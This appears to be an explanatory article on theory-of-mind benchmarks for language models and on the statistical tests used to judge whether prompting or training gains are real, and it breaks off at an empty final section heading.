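# Improving theory of mind in language models by prompting and training: how large the gains are and whether they are statistically significant

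## What theory-of-mind tests ask and what can be changed in a model

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and emotions to others and to use them to predict what they will do. The term comes from a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff on chimpanzees. Developmental psychologists then studied the ability in children, who can usually reason explicitly about other people's beliefs by about the age of four. In recent years researchers have given similar tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text. The ability matters in practice because, for example, a tutor that misjudges what a student already knows will explain the wrong thing. Early models often failed these tests, so many researchers now try to raise models' scores by changing either the prompt or how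 the model learns.

### One story, several questions

The best-known test is the Sally-Anne task, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used with children in 1985. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The children have to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because she did not see Anne move it. This is called a false-belief question because Sally's belief no longer matches the facts.

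It is also a first-order question. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), defines a question's order as the number of mental states one must attribute to answer it. "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second-order. In the plain story its answer is also the basket, but if Sally secretly watches through a window, she will look in the box while Anne still expects her to look in the basket.

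If Sally never leaves and sees Anne move the marble, she will look in the box, and the same question becomes a true-belief question.

A model that tracks only where the marble is will always answer "box." That is correct when the question is where the marble really is, or when Sally saw the move, but wrong in the false-belief story. Researchers therefore rely heavily on false-belief questions. But a model that always names the place where the object started can answer them correctly without representing anyone's belief, and only the true-belief version reveals this.

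### Six tests and what a guess is worth on them

Most of the experiments on improving theory of mind use one or more of six benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions with known answers.

ToMi is the oldest of these tests. Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel published it in 2019. A program assembles short Sally-Anne stories from templates and mixes in distracting sentences. The questions ask where an object is, where it was at the start, where a character thinks it is, and where one character thinks another believes it is (a second-order belief).

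*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced BigToM, which was made by having GPT-4 fill in 200 story templates. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or misses it. The model has to infer what Noor believes, what she will do, or what she must have believed given what she does. Gandhi and colleagues credit a false-belief answer only if the model also gets the matching true-belief version right, which closes the loophole above.

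*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests more deeply nested beliefs. In its stories, five characters move objects between containers and leave the room one after another. In half of the stories, they then tell each other falsehoods. Each story has five questions, from order zero (where is the object really?) to order four (where does A think B thinks C thinks D thinks it is?).

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations instead of stories. A language model wrote the 256 conversations, in which people leave and rejoin the group. In one, Kailey fetches a coffee while Linda tells the others about her golden retriever, and the tested model must say what breed Kailey would think the dog is and who in the group knows the breed. Six types of question test the same piece of knowledge, and the strictest score gives credit only when every answer in the set is right.

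The characters in *OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) have personalities and motives. In a typical story, Amy moves a rubber duck that Sam loves into her own backpack. The model must work out where Sam thinks the duck is, whether Sam would find it harder to reach, and how Sam would feel about the move.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) has the shortest stories, at two sentences each, and avoids giveaway verbs such as "sees" and "thinks". In its lead example, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable.

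| Test | Highest order of belief | Answer format | What random guessing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Second | One of the story's two containers | About 50% |
| BigToM | First | Two options | 50%; 25% if the true- and false-belief versions must both be right |
| Hi-ToM | Fourth | Fifteen options | 6.7% |
| FANToM | Second | Two options for belief; also lists, yes/no and free text | 50% on two-option belief questions; close to 0% on the all-correct score |
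| OpenToM | Second | Mostly two or three options | Macro F1 of about 0.49 (is the object still where it started?) or 0.33 (consequences, attitudes) |
| SimpleToM | First | Two options | 50% |

Xu and colleagues report OpenToM results as macro F1. For each possible answer, this measure combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when it is correct. It then averages the results across the answers. A model that always picks the most common answer scores badly on macro F1. On the attitude questions it gets 0.17, about half the score for random guessing. For questions about the object's exact location, the random baseline is zero. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, report plain accuracy on a selection of OpenToM questions with three to six options, and put chance at about 25%.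 Readers therefore need to know which measure was used to interpret an OpenToM score.

A test's chance level also affects how much improvement a gain in accuracy represents. Suppose a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random among the options on the rest. With a chance level *c*, its accuracy is *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, so *k* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). At 60% accuracy, *k* is 20% on a two-option test and 57% on Hi-ToM. A 10-point gain in accuracy raises *k* by 20 points on a two-option test and by about 11 on Hi-ToM. This calculation doesn't show whether the gain is larger than its standard error, which measures how much the gain would typically vary with a different sample of questions.

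Models seldom guess evenly, however. In the sample story that He and colleagues print, only three of the fifteen options occur in the text. A model that picked one of those three at random would be right about a third of the time, five times the official chance level. On SimpleToM, uneven guessing can instead push scores below chance. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, was right on 95.6% of the awareness questions, 49.5% of the behaviour questions and 15.3% of the judgment questions. Guessing on the two-option judgment questions would give about 50%, but the model systematically called Mary's purchase unreasonable, as though she knew about the mould. An intervention could more than double the judgment score and still leave it below chance.

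### Four places to intervene

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, θ, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Given the text of a prompt, *x*, the model assigns each possible answer a probability, *p*(answer | *x*; θ). Methods for raising a model's score change either θ or *x*, and three of the four usual interventions change θ.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust θ so that the model assigns high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Developers can vary the size of the model and the amount and kind of text, but pretraining is so expensive that most researchers can only compare finished models that happen to differ in these respects.

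Supervised fine-tuning further trains an already trained model on questions paired with correct answers, such as thousands of Sally-Anne stories, each labeled with the correct container. Each step adjusts θ slightly to raise the probability of the correct answer. If the training text also includes worked reasoning, the model learns to reproduce that too.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own reasoning and answer instead of copying a supplied one. A program compares the answer with the correct one, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. Template stories suit this method because the program that generates the story can also compute the correct answer. The Hi-ToM generator, for example, records every character's nested beliefs as events unfold. But the reward usually depends only on the final answer, so a model that finds the right container by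 a shortcut gets the same reward as one that reasons soundly.

The prompt is the easiest thing to change, and changing it alters *x* but leaves the weights θ as they are. The user can ask for step-by-step reasoning, add solved examples, or have the model first list what a character knows. The effect lasts only while the added text is in the prompt. Some prompt methods also use software outside the model. For example, SymbolicToM, which Chen and colleagues describe in their survey, builds a graph of each character's beliefs and passes the model only the sentences relevant to the question.

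Which methods work is some evidence of why the model failed. Saxena and colleagues give two explanations for a wrong answer: the model lacks the reasoning that the question needs, or it has the relevant knowledge and does not apply it. A gain from an instruction alone favours the second explanation, because the instruction does not change the model's weights. A gain from solved examples is harder to interpret because the examples add information. As Saxena and colleagues point out, success with such help does not prove that the knowledge was already in the weights. One method's failure also does not prove that the model is incapable of the task.

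### What a high score shows

Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether any of these scores measure theory of mind. In a preprint that year, Michal Kosinski reported that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in language models. In the version published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) reported that GPT-4 performed at the level of adults on second- to sixth-order questions.

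Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, responded to Kosinski in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In one of Kosinski's tasks, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, so she should believe that it holds chocolate, and GPT-3.5 got this right. Ullman made the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn, but models that had passed the original task still answered that she would believe the label. They seemed to have learned how such stories usually end.

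Natalie Shapira and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, also in 2023, with a wider set of tests. In one of their altered stories, a computer engineer picks up a hard drive labeled "video files", and her boss then tells her that it contains audio and that she should ignore the label. Models did well on standard items and failed on altered ones, which Shapira and colleagues took as evidence of shallow shortcuts. Shortcuts also showed up on benchmarks without altered stories. Yinghui He and colleagues found that 72% of GPT-4's second-order answers on Hi-ToM repeated its first-order answer, although the two correct answers match only 31% of the time. On FANToM, GPT-4 with step-by-step prompting got every question in a set right 26.6% of the time, against 87.5% for people. Kim and colleagues call it "illusory" theory of mind when a model answers some questions correctly but fails others that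 need the same reasoning.

Gandhi and colleagues argue that errors on the altered stories with transparent containers are mistakes about what a person can see, rather than about what the person knows given what they see. When they added a line stating that the character can see through the object, GPT-4 made fewer of these errors. James Strachan and colleagues found in 2024 that people also do worse on the altered stories, though models did significantly worse than people. That weakens Ullman's argument, since a person who makes a mistake about a transparent bag doesn't necessarily lack theory of mind. It doesn't refute the argument, because the larger drop in the models still needs an explanation.

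Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think the two camps are partly answering different questions, namely whether a model gives the same answers as people and whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They compare this to multiplication, where a lookup table can return the right product for every pair of numbers in it without containing any method of multiplying. Both camps can be right, because most of the favourable evidence concerns matching answers, while most of the unfavourable evidence comes from attempts to find out about the computation.

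These results come from GPT-3.5 and the 2023 version of GPT-4, which are long out of date, so their failures are weak evidence of what current systems can do. However, GPT-5 still shows the gap between inferring what someone knows and applying that inference. In the 2026 conference version of SimpleToM, it answered 98.5% of the awareness questions and 40.0% of the judgment questions correctly.

The argument about method has held up better, and it applies directly to attempts to improve a model. Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", in which developers update a model on the items it failed. The model memorizes more answers and scores higher, but its underlying computation stays the same. Solved examples in a prompt can have the same effect. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing openly available models, whose weights stay fixed, because a company can alter a closed model at any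 time. On the FANToM benchmark, Kim and colleagues ran the same named version of GPT-4 with the same step-by-step prompt in June and again in October 2023, and its all-correct score fell from 26.6% to 14.8%. That drop of almost 12 points, without any intervention, is larger than many of the gains that researchers report for their methods.

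## How to tell a gain from chance

A score can change even when the model and prompt stay the same. A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have written, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different accuracy. Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so a second run on the same questions can produce different answers. Before crediting a method with a gain, researchers need to know how large a difference chance alone would produce.

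### Standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. For an accuracy *a* on *n* independent questions, the standard error (the typical variation between draws) is

SE = √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*).

A score of 70% on 400 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/400) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. In about 95% of random samples of questions, the score lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 65.5% to 74.5%.

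If two accuracies come from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

which is larger than either standard error alone.

The imaginary pool of questions matters because research on theory of mind nearly always aims to measure a general ability, not just accuracy on the questions in a test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

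These formulas become unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers every question correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100%, or a Bayesian interval. The formula also doesn't apply to OpenToM's macro F1, which is not a simple average over questions. For the ordinary F1 score, Bowyer and colleagues found that even resampling the questions gave intervals that were too narrow, and they prefer a Bayesian interval.

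### What a p-value says

Dividing a gain by its standard error gives *z*, which researchers use to calculate the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the method had no effect. By convention, they call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the method has no effect, which also depends on how plausible the method was to begin with.

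A two-sided test counts large differences in either direction and requires a *z* beyond 1.96, while a one-sided test counts only gains and requires 1.64. A *z* of 1.8 is therefore significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.036) but not in a two-sided test (p = 0.072). A one-sided test is reasonable only if the researchers chose the direction in advance and would treat even a large fall as "no gain". Prompts and training can make a model worse, so the two-sided test is the safer default.

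A two-sided test is significant at the 5% level exactly when the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The interval is more informative because it also shows which effects remain possible after a non-significant result. For example, *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories change when a different model reads them, found a difference of 0.009 in one comparison on 172 items, with a p-value of 0.46. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more, so the result is as compatible with a small real effect as with none. To show that a method has practically no effect, researchers need an interval that is both narrow and close to zero.

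### One gain, two tests

Suppose a model answers 280 of 400 questions correctly with an ordinary prompt and 296 with a new one. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 74%.

The scores have standard errors of 2.29 and 2.19 points. If we treat them as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √(2.29² + 2.19²) = 3.17 points, so *z* = 4/3.17, or about 1.3. The two-sided p-value is 0.21, so the gain is not significant by this test. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 10.2.

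But both prompts faced the same 400 questions, so one can compare the answers question by question:

| | Right with new prompt | Wrong with new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right with old prompt | 266 | 14 |
| Wrong with old prompt | 30 | 90 |

The 356 questions with the same outcome both times say nothing about which prompt is better. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for right-or-wrong answers, uses only the 44 that changed. If the new prompt made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. With *b* gains and *c* losses,

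*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*) = (30 − 14)/√44 ≈ 2.4.

The two-sided p-value is now 0.016. An exact version of the test computes the coin-toss probabilities directly and works better when there are few changes. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it to compare two models on Yiddish. Here the exact version gives a p-value of 0.023, so the gain is significant by either version.

The two tests give different results because the first assumes that the two sets of answers are unrelated. If they were, about 162 answers would have changed, with roughly 89 gains and 73 losses. The net gain would still be 16 questions, but *z* would be 16/√162, or about 1.3, as in the first test. But a question that is hard with one prompt is usually hard with the other, so many fewer answers change, and a net gain of 16 is less likely to arise by chance. When both conditions use the same questions, the paired test is better,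 and it needs no extra data.

A reader who sees only "70%" and "74%" in a paper cannot run the paired test, but can estimate its result. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the standard error of a paired difference was usually close to that of a single model's score. In the example this is 2.3 points, which gives a *z* of about 1.7 and a p-value of 0.08. This estimate of the standard error is too large here because unusually few answers changed. Readers would not need to estimate it if papers reported how many answers changed in each direction.

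### How large a gain a test can detect

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment finds a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To be significant, the measured gain must exceed 1.96 standard errors. Measured gains scatter around the true one, and for 80% of them to clear that bar, the true gain must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. The smallest reliably detectable gain is therefore about 2.8 standard errors. Starting from 70% accuracy, this gives approximately the following values in percentage points:

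| Questions | Two separate samples | Same questions, Wang's rule | Same questions, 11% of answers change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 13 | 9 |
| 400 | 9 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

The last column uses the share of changed answers from the example. Even at that share, about one in three experiments would miss a true gain of 4 points, compared with about three in four experiments that use two separate samples.

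Miller's own calculation gives a similar result, with 969 questions needed to detect a 3-point gain under plausible assumptions about how closely two models' scores correlate. The ability to detect a gain also depends on how many answers change. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for fairness tests, calculates that with 9 changed answers, about 91% must change in the same direction to reach 80% power. With about 30, 75% is enough.

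Low power also inflates the gains that reach significance. Suppose a method really adds 4 points, and researchers test it on 100 questions, with 11% of answers changing. The standard error is 3.3 points, so a measured gain must exceed 6.5 points to be significant, and any gain that large overstates the true one by more than 60%. If journals and authors favour significant results, published gains will be too large on average. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that low power was common in language research. On three of nine benchmarks, the average claimed improvement was smaller than the test could reliably detect. One of them, MRPC, had 1,725 test items and could reliably detect gains of about 1.6 points, but the average claimed gain was 0.6.

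Asking each question several times helps too. With *K* answers per question, the variance of a score (its squared standard error) is

(variance between questions + variance between answers/*K*)/*n*.

Sampling more answers per question reduces only the noise from the randomness of the answers, not the noise from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Wang finds that in paired comparisons, the randomness of the answers usually matters more than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for significance in an unpaired test and by 8 in a paired one. Averaging many answers per question in the paired test lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

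### Several questions about one story

All of these calculations assume that the questions are independent, but theory-of-mind questions often aren't. On Hi-ToM, for example, a model that makes a mistake about who left the room may get several of a story's five questions wrong. Those five questions therefore provide less information than five questions about different stories.

Clustered standard errors correct for this. For every pair of questions from the same story, the method multiplies the two questions' deviations from the average score. It then sums these products, divides by *n*², and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. If a model tends to get questions from the same story right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For a paired comparison, the same calculation uses each question's change in score instead of its score.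 On results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the correction multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on one reading test and by 3.05 on another.

If each story has *m* questions whose results have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). Suppose the 400 questions in the example came from 80 stories with five questions each. With a correlation of 0.3 between the gains and losses within a story, the factor is 1.48, and McNemar's *z* falls from 2.4 to 1.6. Any correlation above about 0.13 would make the result non-significant.

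The strength of such correlations depends on the test. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured a correlation of 0.74 among school mathematics problems made from the same template, but only about 0.04 among programming tasks from the same software project. When Qiu drew 100 mathematics problems from 100 different templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points between draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, and in the second it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ. Theory-of-mind stories made from templates may behave more like the mathematics problems than the programming tasks, so a thousand questions from a few templates can be much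 weaker evidence than a thousand independent questions.

### Many comparisons at once

An experiment with four methods and five benchmarks involves twenty comparisons with the baseline. If none of the methods worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with twenty tests a p-value must be below 0.0025. Holm's procedure gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*k*, where *k* is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. With five p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.016, 0.030 and 0.200, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.01, and only the first passes. Holm's first four thresholds are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167 and 0.025,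 so the first three pass.

Uncorrected tests are still common. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026), which presents a way for one language model to pass information to another without text, compares four versions of its method with a rival on four benchmarks. It marks nine of the sixteen comparisons as significant, using one-sided tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Under Holm's procedure, the six with p-values below 0.001 would easily remain significant, but the two with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 would not.

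Correcting for multiple comparisons makes small effects harder to detect. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, correcting for 666 comparisons raised the smallest detectable difference at 100 items from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Researchers can limit this increase by choosing a few main comparisons beforehand. *Qistas* tests only whole categories of questions and reports only intervals for subsets of 30 to 40 pairs. When researchers rank several methods on the same items, they can run one overall test, such as the Friedman test, before the pairwise tests.

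### Training runs, judges and prompt wordings

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add their own random variation. A number called the seed determines, among other things, the order of the training examples, and different seeds produce different models from the same data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a model that reasons in Greek, identical except for the seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Their standard deviation of 4.4 points was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in that study.

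McNemar's test doesn't account for variation between training runs. It can show that one trained model beats the original, but not that the training method would do so again. If the 4-point gain in the example came from a single run, and the standard deviation between runs was 4.4 points, the combined standard error would be √(1.66² + 4.4²) = 4.7 points and *z* would be only 0.85. Three runs give a very rough estimate of this variation, which differs widely between methods. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), one method's scores on a test ranged from 68.4% to 83.2% across three seeds, while two other methods' scores stayed within 1.6 points. Training runs can be expensive to repeat, and many studies report only one.

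In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested published gains more strictly, using mathematics competitions of 30 or 40 questions. Rerunning a finished model on so few questions could shift its score by 5 to 15 points, and they recommend at least ten runs. Among small models trained with reinforcement learning, most gains over one widely used starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, were not significant. One family of models with reported gains of 10 to 15 points showed no significant improvement. Gains from supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning held up, as did many from reinforcement learning on base models. The error bars include variation between runs on the same questions but not variation from the choice of questions, so even the gains that held up are somewhat less certain than they look.

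If another language model grades free-text answers, the scores also depend on which model is the judge. In a safety benchmark analysed in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in ratings. Multiple-choice tests largely avoid this problem.

For prompting methods, the corresponding problem is wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed prompts without changing the correct answer, for example by adding typos or extra spaces, or by paraphrasing. A single type of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. In the worst case, typos and similar damage to words lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points. The worst paraphrase lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by less than 1.2 points on average, though GPT-5, running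 with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. But Romanou and colleagues paraphrased only the questions, not the instructions that a prompting method adds. A gain from one wording of "think about what Sally knows" could therefore come from the idea or from that particular wording. Testing several wordings of both the new prompt and the ordinary one would help show which.

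## Solved examples and step-by-step instructions

In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved models' answers to reasoning problems. Jason Wei and colleagues found that solved examples also helped when the examples showed the reasoning as well as the answer. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey (2023), in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, tested both methods on theory of mind.

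The models tested were GPT-4 and three versions of GPT-3.5: Davinci-2, Davinci-3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the original ChatGPT model. The 16 test scenarios were adapted from brain-imaging research. In one, Sarah puts her shoes under her dress and goes shopping. Her sister then borrows the shoes and leaves them under the bed. The model has to say whether Sarah will assume that the shoes are still under the dress.

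Each model answered with four prompts: the question alone, the question with the step-by-step instruction, the question after two solved examples, and the question with both. In one of the examples, Ian eats Anne's lasagna while she is out and refills the dish with spaghetti. The worked answer explains that Anne doesn't know this because she wasn't there. Some of the accuracies below follow from the differences that Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey report:

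| Model | Question alone | Step by step | Two solved examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci-2 | about 68% | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| Davinci-3 | about 63% | higher | slightly higher still | 83% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | about 50% | about 56% | about 75% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | about 79% | about 89% | slightly higher still | 100% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's 25-point gain from two examples had a p-value below 0.001. So did its 6-point gain from the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4's 10-point gain from the same instruction, and the gains from using the examples and the instruction together. Davinci-2 was the only model that did not benefit, and the only one that OpenAI had not trained on people's ratings of its answers. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey suggest that this training may enable a model to use such prompts, but they base this on only one model without the training.

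GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain comes partly from a change in how it answered. With the question alone, it often replied that the story did not contain enough information, which counted as wrong. The hand scoring may also have favoured longer answers. An answer that called the matter unclear still counted as correct if it included the right reasoning as one possibility, and a model that writes out its steps has more chances to do that. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey say that there were few such borderline answers and that most came from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

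### Sixteen scenarios, twenty runs each

Each accuracy is an average over 320 answers, since each model answered 16 scenarios 20 times each. To compute error bars, Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey treated each run through the 16 scenarios as a separate participant. The error bars therefore show how much the score would vary if the same model answered the same scenarios again, but not how much it would vary with 16 different scenarios.

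The distinction matters here because the models mostly repeated their answers across runs. With the question alone, Davinci-3 got six scenarios wrong in all 20 runs. Its overall accuracy of about 63% implies that it got the other ten right almost every time. GPT-4 averaged 16% on four scenarios and must have got the other twelve right almost every time. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between GPT-4's answers to the same scenario. By the formula for clustered questions, the standard error is then √(1 + 19 × 0.8) ≈ 4 times as large as it would be for independent answers, so the 320 answers contain about as much information as 20 independent ones.

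GPT-4's entire 21-point gain therefore comes from four scenarios. Counting each scenario once gives four improvements and no declines, so the exact paired test's p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. At least six scenarios would have to change, all in the same direction, for the p-value to fall below 0.05. GPT-4 had only four scenarios to fix, so no prompt could have given it a significant gain on this test. A paired t-test, which also uses the size of each gain, gives a p-value of about 0.04. Both p-values are well above 0.001, and the t-test is unreliable when twelve differences are near zero and four are very large.

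GPT-3.5-Turbo had more room to improve. If each scenario counts as only one answer, which is the strictest assumption, its rise from 50% to 75% has a standard error of 16.5 points and a p-value of about 0.13. Its rise from 50% to 91% with both additions has a p-value of about 0.004. So the 41-point gain probably extends to other scenarios of this kind, but the 25-point gain may not. These are rough, unpaired estimates. A paired test on the scenario-level results might give lower p-values, and anyone can run one because Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey published the raw answers.

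They also tested whether the models were just copying the reasoning in the examples. For the scenarios that GPT-4 and Davinci-3 had failed, they replaced the examples about beliefs with ones about maps and satellite photographs, or about the consequences of everyday actions, such as taking a roommate's lunch. Both models still improved. GPT-4 also cannot simply have copied the final answers, because both belief examples end in "No" and the right answer to two of its four failed scenarios is "Yes". The examples seem to have prompted more careful reasoning in general, rather than teaching the models anything about beliefs.

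### Later tests of the same prompts

In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) introduced StorySim, a program they have since revised. It generates new stories, which a model is very unlikely to have seen in training. In the main experiments, eight characters move between rooms over 100 events, and the model must say, for example, where Bob thinks Alice is (a first-order question). Step-by-step prompting did not significantly improve the performance of GPT-4 or DeepSeek's R1 on first-order questions. Three solved examples barely changed the scores of most Qwen3.5 models, though the smallest model gained 6 points.

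On 100 stories, a 6-point gain is well within the range of chance. A test of that size would have detected a 25-point gain but could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points. The starting prompt was also better than the one in the 2023 experiment. Getachew and Saparov had compared twelve wordings and kept one that did at least as well as the rest. This prompt explains who can see whom and states that the story contains enough information to answer. That statement addresses the non-answers that had lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores, although GPT-4 still often replied that it lacked information.

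Winnie Street and colleagues, in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, compared two prompt formats. One used the instructions written for human participants, including a request to read the story twice. The other contained only the story, the question and the labels "Question" and "Answer". GPT-4 got 87.9% of the theory-of-mind statements right with the human instructions and 89.3% with the shorter format (p = 0.71). The four other models also showed no significant difference between the formats.

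This is weaker evidence against step-by-step prompting than it may seem, because neither format asked for reasoning or included solved examples. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities the model gave to "true" and "false" as its next word, so the model could not write out any steps. The 95% interval for GPT-4 is also wide, running from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 9. Some changes of wording did affect weaker models. PaLM, an older Google model, answered "true" 73% of the time when the choices were listed as "true or false" and 47% when they were listed as "false or true".

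Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) later reported more favourable results in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. With step-by-step prompting, DeepSeek-V3's score on Hi-ToM rose from 66.5% to 72.3%, and that of Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, rose from 52.5% to 64.7%. It is unclear how much of these gains came from the prompt, because Hi-ToM comes in two copies, one for each type of prompt, and their answer keys differ. You, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Belief Nesting* that the copies list different correct answers for 138 of the 600 questions, so a model that gave exactly the same answers with both prompts could still get two different scores. Gong and colleagues' overall scores are exactly the averages of the two prompts' scores, which suggests that they used these copies.

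### Models that reason by default

Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. R1 is one of them, so telling it to think step by step unsurprisingly made little difference.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, compared Anthropic's Claude with its thinking mode on and off. The setting made no difference on Sally-Anne stories, where Claude was always right. On stories modelled on Tomer Ullman's altered tasks, Claude averaged 0.71 out of 1 with thinking and 0.50 without. De Haan and colleagues call this difference significant, but the 14 questions come from only seven kinds of alteration. Four kinds improved and none got worse, so the exact paired test again gives a p-value of 0.125.

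Claude's mistakes with thinking off show what the extra reasoning may do. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes". Claude first answered that Jake would believe the label, but when asked why, it switched to the right answer. With thinking on, a model can make that correction before it answers. In the reasoning summaries, Claude also lists, unprompted, what each character believes, which is a step the perspective-taking prompt SimToM requires. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and does not give them a new ability.

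More reasoning does not always improve accuracy. De Haan and colleagues reprint results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 on a reworded version of ToMi. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini from low to high increased its accuracy on false-belief questions from 62.5% to 99.5% but reduced its accuracy on true-belief questions from 65.5% to 28.5%, leaving the average at 64.0%. At high effort, the model treated characters as mistaken more often, whether they were or not. A study that used only false-belief questions would have reported a 37-point gain. With more effort, the true-belief accuracy of OpenAI's larger o1 rose instead, from 37% to 49%.

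Gong and colleagues found that the score of OpenAI's o3 on Hi-ToM fell from 83.8% to 69.3% as they raised its reasoning effort. They argue that long deliberation harms theory of mind. However, they limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, so some failures may be responses cut off before the model reached an answer. R1's errors clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about where such a limit would fall at four characters per token. Stopping the reasoning of the smaller Qwen3-8B at 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its score from 48.1% to 70.6%, which fits either explanation.

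### How much room is left

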